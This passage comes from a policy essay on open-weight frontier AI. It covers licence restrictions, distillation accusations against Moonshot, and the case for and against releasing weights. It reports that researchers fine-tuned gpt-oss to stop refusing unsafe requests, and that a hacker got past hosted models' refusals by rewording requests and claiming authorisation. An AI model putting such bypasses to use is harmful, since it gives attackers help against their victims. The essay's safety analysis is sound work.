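Detection is difficult even when the suspected user is a well-known company. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that the discovery drew hundreds of thousands of views online. Moonshot at first raised a possible breach of the display rule, since Cursor's reported revenue was above $20 million a month and its interface did not mention Kimi. Moonshot later confirmed that Cursor had access under an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes a Cursor co-founder calling the omission "a miss".

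The suspected breach turned out not to be one, and Moonshot itself seems to have needed time to establish that, even though the product was on public sale and thousands of programmers could examine it. Outsiders have no such access when a criminal group or a government office runs the weights on its own computers.

If Meta finds a breach of its licence, it may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta can't check whether the user has done so, and it can't disable the copy. It could sue, but the licence sends all disputes to the courts of California, which is useful against an American company but of little use against a user with no business or property in the United States.

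Critics most often cite the case of Llama in China. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it. They conclude that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal restrictions on them. If the allegations are correct, the ban failed to stop the kind of user it was meant to stop, one who could work in private and beyond the reach of a Californian court. The case does not show that such bans never work, because users who read the terms and then chose another model or dropped a plan would leave no trace.

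Still, a licence's ban mostly deters people who were unlikely to do serious harm. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, which criminals built on the open model GPT-J to write malware and phishing emails. People who sell such tools already risk prison, and breaching a licence adds little to that risk.

Use restrictions could have more effect through hosting companies. Meta's policy forbids licensees to "allow others to use" Llama for the banned purposes, so a host that ignores what its customers do risks losing its own licence. Hosts have offices, bank accounts and reputations, and unlike Meta they can cut off a customer within minutes. Their role matters more for very large models such as Kimi K3, which takes up 1.56 terabytes, so most people can use it only through a host. The K3 licence requires nearly every large host to sign an agreement with Moonshot, but it has no list of banned uses,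 and its only restriction on use is that users must obey the law. Moonshot could put safety conditions in those agreements, but the public text is about payment and credit.

Bans on harmful use therefore probably restrain companies with something to lose and hardly anyone else. They are a poor substitute for the safeguards a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

### The cost to lawful users

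Critics of use restrictions argue that they obstruct lawful users more than they stop harmful ones. One obstacle arises when developers combine material under different licences. Free software projects often use the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who shares a modified program to give others the same freedoms and forbids them from adding restrictions. A developer who merges GPL code with material that nobody may use for military purposes cannot satisfy both licences, so cannot lawfully share the result. Custom licences make this worse, since each new list of banned uses may conflict with all the others.

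The release of M2.7 led to a long argument about its licence on the MiniMax discussion page at Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models. One user claimed that the military ban made M2.7 useless for contributing to most free software. In the user's example, a volunteer uses the model to fix a Linux graphics driver, companies later ship Linux in their products, and the code then violates MiniMax's licence. This reading stretches the text, because the licence restricts uses of the model intended mainly for commercial gain, and a volunteer's repair doesn't become commercial when a company later benefits from it. The licence also doesn't state that it covers code the model writes, though its references to "derivatives" leave this unclear.

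Doubt about the terms can itself deter users. Another user asked whether writing a commercial application with M2.7 required permission, and other users replied with guesses. A third expected to look for another model because a project might "potentially make one cent". A MiniMax employee assured them that personal use was completely free, but users answered that only the licence text counts, and the text at the time did not include that promise. The current version expressly permits personal coding and application development, which removes some of the doubt, but it does not clearly cover a hobbyist who later sells the application.

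Llama's terms may also restrict organisations with no harmful aims. An electricity company would want legal advice before using Llama 4 in a control room, because Llama's policy bans uses related to operating critical infrastructure. A security team that writes attack code to test its own network may break the rule against creating malicious code. A publisher that uses Llama loses its licence on the day it sues Meta for training the model on its books. In April 2025 Willison thought that Llama's terms had become a liability for Meta, since good alternatives existed and the licence was "just limiting enough" to make people choose them instead.

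The evidence for this deterrent effect consists mostly of complaints and predictions. It does not show how many companies have turned a model down because of its licence, and the quick spread of Kimi K3 to seven hosts suggests that large businesses will accept custom terms if they want the model enough. Such terms are probably harder on small users, who can't afford a lawyer and have no contact at the developer.

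The MiniMax employee gave two reasons for the restrictions. Some hosts had served badly degraded copies of earlier models, for example by compressing the weights too far, and customers had blamed MiniMax. The company was also divided over whether to publish the weights at all. The employee had pushed for publication, called the licence the best available outcome, and warned that a backlash would strengthen the colleagues who had opposed publication.

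Several users replied that the complaint about bad copies is a reason to control the name. MiniMax could let anyone host the model but allow only hosts that met its standards to call it MiniMax. Its licence instead requires commercial users to display the name. One user recommended the Affero GPL, a version of the GPL under which companies that modify a program and offer it over a network must share their changes. Some database makers have adopted it after trying more restrictive terms, including Elasticsearch in 2024 and Redis in May 2025. The drawback for a model developer is that hosts could still sell an unmodified model without paying anything.

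If a developer would otherwise keep a model closed, even people who complain about a restricted licence are better off with the weights than without them. This argument supports limits on hosting and commercial use, which protect the developer's income. It gives little support to bans on harmful use, since those bring in no money.

### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation, which here means training a rival model on another model's answers, has caused more conflict than any other use of a model, and some weight licences regulate it. Meta allows people to train other models on Llama 4's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". A licence that MiniMax used for some of its models has a similar naming rule. These rules are nearly impossible to enforce, because a person who runs a private copy can produce millions of answers that nobody else sees.

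Companies that sell hosted access commonly forbid distillation by competitors in their terms of service, and they can at least search account records for violations. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of secretly copying its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Brussels Times' *White House accuses China of clandestinely copying US AI* reports both accusations.

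The dispute reached the White House after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model in mid-July. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against foreign models built on stolen technology (Quartz, 2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, one of the Claude models, to develop K3. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, and that it could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection.

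American companies routinely distill their own models, so the administration had to explain what was wrong with Moonshot's alleged conduct. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials accept distillation as an ordinary technique but treat it as theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts, evasive access or breaches of an American company's terms.

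Four days before the release of the weights, Park (2026) covered the accusation in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*. Moonshot had not responded by then. One employee, Randy Xia, did reply in public, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and launch a frontier model in 15 days, and joked that this would be a Guinness world record.

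The joke works well against the idea that Moonshot made K3 entirely from Fable's answers, but less well against what Kratsios alleged, that Moonshot distilled Fable while developing K3. A company can train most of a model on other material and add a rival's answers in the last stage, which takes much less time. The dates are also doubtful. Raschka's comparison of open and closed models implies that Claude Fable 5 was publicly available by 9 June, which would have given Moonshot about five weeks.

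China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation, in a statement translated in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also calling distillation widespread in both countries. Widespread distillation would help Moonshot's case only if the denial failed, and it has no bearing on the charge about fraudulent accounts.

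The White House's accusation that Moonshot used distillation to build Kimi K3 is plausible but unproven. The White House has the burden of proof, and it had published little evidence. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to this lack of evidence, and some noted K3's own technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since a company can do both. Anthropic's figures from February are more specific, but they concern accounts that existed months before K3 and cannot show what went into it.

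Even if Moonshot did what Kratsios alleged, the law offers Anthropic limited help. RedMonk places distillation in a grey area of copyright and gives this as the reason developers rely on their terms of service. The Brussels Times oversimplifies the law when it describes distillation as legal with permission and illegal when done secretly. Distillation doesn't copy the weights, so it would not infringe a copyright in them even if one existed. It does use the model's answers, but a text that no person wrote may have no copyright, and learning a skill from a text differs from reproducing its wording. CyberScoop calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught", and American developers would have to be careful with a copyright claim because they have defended their own training on other people's writing as lawful.

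Contract law fits the alleged conduct better than copyright law. Whoever opened the accounts accepted Anthropic's terms, and a breach doesn't depend on copyright. Anthropic would have to show that the people behind the false names were acting for Moonshot, and then collect damages from a company in Beijing. Depending on the facts, the false accounts might also support a fraud claim. But the contract would not bind the thousands of people and companies that have since downloaded K3, who never agreed to it. Winning in court would not in itself stop anyone from using the weights. Sanctions of the kind Bessent threatened could discourage American companies from using the model, and the government would not need to win a copyright or contract case first.

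## The argument against releasing frontier weights

Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, neither a court nor a government can do much about their copies. Opponents of releasing frontier weights conclude that developers have to prevent harm before publication. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor how people use it.
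3. The release gives malicious users help that they could not otherwise get.
4. The added harm is grave enough to outweigh the benefits of the release.

If all four premises hold for a model, its developer should keep the weights private. Developers can't recall or monitor any open-weight model, even a small, weak one. The case against a particular release therefore depends on how much the model would add to what malicious users can already do, and on how bad the results would be.

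People can accept this reasoning without wanting to ban open weights. In July 2026 Anthropic published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban on open weights as a category. He still thought open-weight models could carry more risk than closed ones, and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and would profit from limits on free competitors, which is a reason to check its premises carefully. Nobody can settle the claim that the harm outweighs the benefits without counting the benefits too, but there is already a good deal of evidence on the other three claims.

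### Nobody can recall published weights

Both sides largely accept that publishing a model's weights is permanent. A developer that withholds a harmless model can still publish it later, but one that publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back. Publication therefore requires stronger evidence of safety than a hosted launch does, and that evidence is hard to get from current tests. David Krueger, a professor at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

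A published model can also become more dangerous after release, even though its weights stay the same. Hackers increasingly run models inside a harness, software that guides the model through a long task, manages its memory and gives it tools. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, says a sophisticated harness can turn even an older open model such as DeepSeek into a powerful hacking tool (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). A test before release measures what a model can do with the harnesses available at the time. The operator of a hosted model can test it again when better harnesses appear and tighten the safeguards.

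But the permanence of a release is not itself a harm, since a chemistry textbook is just as hard to recall. The danger from a published model can also shrink with time, as defenders repair the weaknesses it can be used to exploit and better models replace it. GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld as a risk, is still public, and few people would now call it a threat. Hosting companies could withdraw the largest models, which would stop casual users but not a criminal group or a government that had kept a copy and could afford the servers to run it.

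### What happens to safeguards in published weights

AISI and SaferAI found Chinese open-weight models that refused few or no unsafe requests, which left open how well serious safety training would survive an attack. OpenAI had tested this on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers usually report how often the released version of a model refuses unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore modified gpt-oss themselves, as such an attacker would.

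They imagined an opponent with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

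The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" capability threshold in its safety framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the other three. Compared with other open-weight models, it roughly tied on two tests, scored slightly higher than the best of them on another, and clearly led on a set of troubleshooting questions written by PhD biologists. It did better than human experts at long written answers about biological threats, but worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four more tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it was about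 level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, but no version of it did better than o3 on any test. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

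According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area even after this fine-tuning, and that on most biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near its level.

The experiment strongly supports the claim that attackers can remove safeguards. OpenAI's extensive training of gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests gave almost no protection against a capable opponent. The release was defensible because the model's ability was limited, and that protection disappears as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They also warned that they might have underestimated gpt-oss, since their training data was limited and their harness was simple. Their cybersecurity results are already out of date as a guide to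 current models, because by November 2026 AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into simulated company networks by itself.

Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for another purpose. Standard tests often missed the change, so a business could deploy an unsafe version without knowing it.

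#### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Besides training a model to refuse, a developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing the relevant texts from the training data. OpenAI did this in part for gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving the data from several biology collections. Halving the data apparently had little effect. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced.

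More thorough filtering works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used automated filters to remove texts related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models did poorly on questions about such threats but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods applied after training.

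That is the best result so far for a safeguard inside published weights, but it leaves much unprotected. The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search, so the method offers little protection against a person who already has the right documents. An attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed could also train for much longer than the experiment did. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and a model of that size may be able to infer some of the removed information from related material that the filters left in.

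Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove papers on enhancing viruses without losing much that most customers want. But hacking relies on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming, so removing all the relevant material would probably ruin the model for its main commercial use.

Modular training, a newer approach, aims to concentrate a dangerous ability in a separate part of the model so that the developer can leave that part out of the published copy. Amodei's statement mentions 2026 research on such methods by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, and calls them promising without claiming that they solve the problem. Even a perfect separation would not stop users from supplying the missing information themselves, or from training a replacement for the missing part if they had suitable data. Hacking would also remain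 difficult to handle this way, because a developer can leave out an ability only if it can be separated from useful ones.

#### How much monitoring achieves

A developer can watch for misuse only on hosted models. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), criminals are adopting AI partly because open-weight models are approaching the hacking ability of closed ones, which gives attackers more options outside monitored services.

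The advantage of hosted models is smaller than it looks, though, at least in cybersecurity. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of questionable skill who used the hosted models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Claude flagged nine. After each flag, the hacker reworded the request, insisted that the work was authorised, and got the help. The firm OALABS Research reconstructed the attacks from a copy of the hacker's working files.

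Uren argues that legitimate security testing and criminal hacking look the same unless one knows who is asking. If so, part of the problem comes from the task itself and would remain even if every model were closed. Uren adds that the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on a private machine. Had the hacker done that, no company could have closed the account or improved its filters after learning of the case.

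The safeguards premise is therefore right about open weights, but it supports withholding them only to the extent that safeguards on hosted models work better. For hacking, the difference is modest when the provider doesn't know its customers. It is probably larger for biological weapons, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so a provider can refuse nearly all such requests with little harm to legitimate users.

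### What a release adds

A model can be dangerous, permanent and unprotected and still make no difference, if malicious users can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. The idea entered this debate mainly through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it:

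1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Criminals can use an open model to write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing their passwords, but they could already write such emails by hand or copy old ones. Mail filters and browser warnings also act on where a message comes from and where its links lead, so better prose gets past only some of the defences. An assessment that showed only that the model writes convincing emails would therefore exaggerate the added risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied their steps to published studies of misuse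 and found the research too incomplete to establish the marginal risk of open models.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss examines the threat and the comparison with other models much more carefully, but it covers the defences only thinly. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk. Test scores cannot show whether a DNA supplier would refuse a suspicious order or whether a hospital has updated its software.

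The answer also depends on the baseline, meaning what the assessor assumes people can already use. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered biosecurity questions with the help of several leading AI models. They were about four times as accurate as novices who had only internet search. The models in the trial included hosted ones such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Publishing the weights of an equally able model adds little if a malicious novice can get the same answers from those hosted models, but it may add nearly the whole fourfold gain if they refuse.

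OpenAI chose a baseline that favoured release. For the biology tests, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse, reasoning that attackers might get past the public version's refusals. This assumes attackers can already use everything o3 can do, so it understates the marginal risk to the extent that o3's safeguards work. Wallace and colleagues' decision not to fine-tune the competing open-weight models for harm had the opposite effect. It probably made those models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands, and so made gpt-oss look like a larger advance.

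### How small steps add up

Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks the ability to give a novice seriously dangerous help, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than four points above the best published one, which is about the lead that the fine-tuned gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests. Each release then becomes the baseline for the next. The last column of the table shows a different rule, which allows at most 12 points above the original 40.

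| Release | Score | Gain over the last release | Gain since the start | Four-point rule | Fixed limit of 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 44 | 4 | 4 | Passes | Passes |
| 2nd | 48 | 4 | 8 | Passes | Passes |
| 3rd | 52 | 4 | 12 | Passes | Passes |
| 4th | 56 | 4 | 16 | Passes | Fails |
| 10th | 80 | 4 | 40 | Passes | Fails |

Under the four-point rule, every release passes, but the tenth reaches the dangerous level. With a new model every two months, this would take 20 months. The same thing happens if hosted models count towards the baseline, since developers of open-weight models a few months behind the hosted ones can always claim that their models add little.

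Equal improvements on a test can also lead to unequal increases in harm, so a developer who treats a later improvement as no bigger than an earlier one may underestimate its risk. Suppose an attack has ten independent stages, all of which must succeed, and a model gets its user through each stage 80% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A model that manages 84% per stage raises this to 17%. Later in the series, the same four-point improvement, from 92% to 96% per stage, raises the attack's chance of success from 43% to 66%.

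The developer of the tenth model can fairly answer that withholding it would leave the ninth public at 76 points, so its own decision affects only the last four. That is the right calculation for someone who controls only one release. But the developers of the previous nine models could say the same, and their releases together added 36 points. A regulator or an industry agreement covers the whole series, so it needs a limit on the total as well as on each step. Wallace and colleagues similarly recommended considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk, so that a series of releases does not bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

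A fixed limit, however, works only if nearly everyone observes it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If a developer outside the agreement publishes a model at 60 points, the others gain little safety by stopping at 52, and they lose customers. So the baseline problem is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one for restraint by a single company.

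### Who gains from the weights

"Malicious users" covers people with very different needs. Zhang proposes describing them by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang argues that unless assessors agree on the kind of attacker they have in mind, each will measure change from a different baseline.

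Zhang considers two cases. The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone and has access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to prepare. This person already understands the biology, so a model would help mainly with planning and logistics. The second is a group of five criminals with rented infrastructure, between $50,000 and $1 million, and a plan to get paid within a week. They know little about their target, so a model would help them most by researching it and supplying the expertise they lack. A test of factual knowledge would therefore better measure how much a model helps the criminals than how much it helps the researcher.

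Publishing the weights instead of hosting the model would also help the two differently, a comparison Zhang does not make. The criminals can run a model on rented servers and try again after each failure, and they have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. The researcher could not afford the hardware for a frontier model. Zhang describes this person as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, yet assigns them the technical skill of people who run models themselves. The discrepancy matters for open weights because someone who can use only a chatbot benefits from a release only after someone else has set the model up.

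However, that happens often. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have public "uncensored" versions, and Axios reports that underground markets sell custom models and AI hacking services. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, who resembles neither of Zhang's two cases but could do the expensive work once and pass the result to people like them. An assessment of only what each user could do alone will miss this.

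Strong states probably gain least from the release of frontier weights. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that, in the period to 2027, only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own offensive models. The rest, who make up most attackers, would use off-the-shelf models. A state that can train its own model does not need anyone else's weights. What criminal gangs and weaker states can do with AI depends much more on what developers publish or sell.

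Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers and found that they varied greatly in how they described possible attackers. Magic, for example, specified a computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while others named no attacker. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have the most reason to describe possible attackers, had mostly published no such descriptions.

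### Evidence of misuse

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. Its officials said that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The programs' creators had meant them for testing a client's defences, but the attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission.

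The NCSC's finding supports the case against release in that attackers do use open models, and the NCSC counts the models' low price among the reasons attacks have become faster and more persistent. But if criminals can also buy access to closed models from black-market resellers, keeping weights private does not keep the ability from them, and some of those who now use open models would presumably switch. Resold access is easier to disrupt, since a provider that discovers a resold account can close it and the reseller has to find another. The NCSC gave no figures for how many attackers used each source, so its finding cannot show how many attacks would have failed without open models.

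Other parts of the report also limit how much the open models could have added. The officials said that none of the weaknesses were new, the tools gave the agents "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. They still credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. So the marginal risk here comes mainly from the number and speed of attacks. This can do serious damage, and Johnson writes that the effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

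The finding also applies more to past releases than to the newest ones. Loui told a conference in November that many attackers relied on older models whose "safeguards are easy to overcome". Withholding the next frontier model would leave those in circulation. It might still matter, because the old, cheap models available to attackers in 2027 will include those that developers publish in 2026.

Biological weapons have no comparable record, so the case against release rests on tests, trials and expert judgement. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse should not be mistaken for evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, because several years without such an attack are some evidence that the models published in those years did not make one easy. But they are little evidence about much more capable models, and the possible harm is far greater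 than in most cybercrime. Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn widely available materials into viruses able to cause a pandemic, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a developer who waited for the first attack before judging the risk would learn of the danger too late to withdraw the weights.

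## The argument for releasing frontier weights

The fullest recent defence of open weights is an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 companies and organisations signed on 24 July. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and American officials were considering how to keep Chinese models out of the country. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived proposals from the previous year, one to put Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and another to make American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Senior officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New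 York Times reporting.

The letter does not mention China. It defends open weights in general, although the Council on Foreign Relations noted that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban them. Open weights are still hard to separate from the issue of China, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

The list of signatories grew quickly. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 on the first day, including OpenAI. Two days later there were 50, with Google and the chipmaker AMD among the new names, according to ITHome's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to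 sign. The administration backed off for the time being, but in August officials were still separately negotiating restrictions on Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The letter's signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They do not ask any developer to publish anything, so Google and OpenAI could sign while keeping their best models closed. The letter therefore argues that developers should be free to release weights. Whether a developer should release a particular frontier model also depends on the marginal risk.

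### What Anthropic accepts and what it disputes

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in the statement published by Anthropic.

| Claim in the letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Access: start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own | Agrees |
| Competition: more developers, cloud companies and application makers can challenge each other | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
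| Control: customers keep their data, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
| Scrutiny: outside researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards | Denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Defence: people protecting computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' | Denies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers |

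In both denials, Amodei rejected a stronger claim than the signatories had made. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified copies are hard to trace and nobody can reverse a release. Amodei was also cautious. He thought it "at least as likely" that openness would favour attackers, and wanted tests before release to settle the matter.

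Both sides also oppose a ban. Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The two sides disagree mainly about scrutiny and defence, and most of the evidence on those questions is recent.

### Access, competition and control

The claim about access is the easiest to support. Webull reported that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said people had downloaded Google's open-weight Gemma models more than 300 million times. That figure includes repeated downloads, and Gemma models are small, so it indicates wide use but not that open models compete at the frontier.

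Prices are better evidence of competition. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* says Kimi K3 scores near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), published in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, puts the average performance gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones at 3.3%, without naming a source. If the gap is that small for ordinary tasks, customers can credibly threaten to switch. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

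None of this measures how much closed developers have lowered their prices because of open rivals, and the letter contains no figures. K3 was already cheap at launch, when only Moonshot sold it, so part of the pressure on prices came from a new competitor rather than from open weights. After the weights were released, most other hosts charged the same prices as Moonshot.

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Axios' profile of Anthropic says both models were offline for nearly three weeks. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model does not lose it when a government acts against the developer. Lawful users therefore benefit from the fact that nobody can recall released weights, which is also the main objection to releasing them. The benefit is smaller for users who rely on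 hosting companies to run the largest models, because a government can order those companies to stop offering them.

### Concentration of power

The signatories also fear that a few companies will control a technology on which everyone else depends. In a post quoted in Axios's report on the proposed bans, David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

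Amodei worries most that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

Open weights spread the use of existing models much more reliably than they spread the ability to make new ones. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and those few decide whether to publish its weights. When Meta launched Muse Spark without weights, users of its Llama models could keep their copies but could not obtain the new model's weights. A start-up that builds on open weights can therefore keep the model it has, but still depends on a wealthy developer's willingness to publish newer ones.

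At present that developer is usually Chinese. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, notes that a week before the letter President Xi Jinping had also championed openness, calling for "a symphony of global cooperation" in AI. American businesses that switch from Claude or GPT to downloaded models depend less on two American companies, but may come to depend on three or four Chinese ones for newer models. The letter's remedy is to help more American developers publish weights, which would reduce both kinds of dependence if enough of them did.

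### Outside scrutiny

The signatories support their claim about scrutiny by comparing open weights with open-source software, which they think showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. When a volunteer finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a repair, and users install it because they want to be safe. If a researcher finds that an open-weight model readily helps people write malware, the developer can publish a safer version, but criminals will keep the old one. Outside scrutiny therefore protects users who want a safe model but does little about those who want a dangerous one. Also, nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code.

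Open weights help safety research. OpenAI could study a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss because it held the weights, and outsiders could attempt the same experiment only after it published them. Their findings can also help people who never use an open model, since better training or testing methods work on closed models too.

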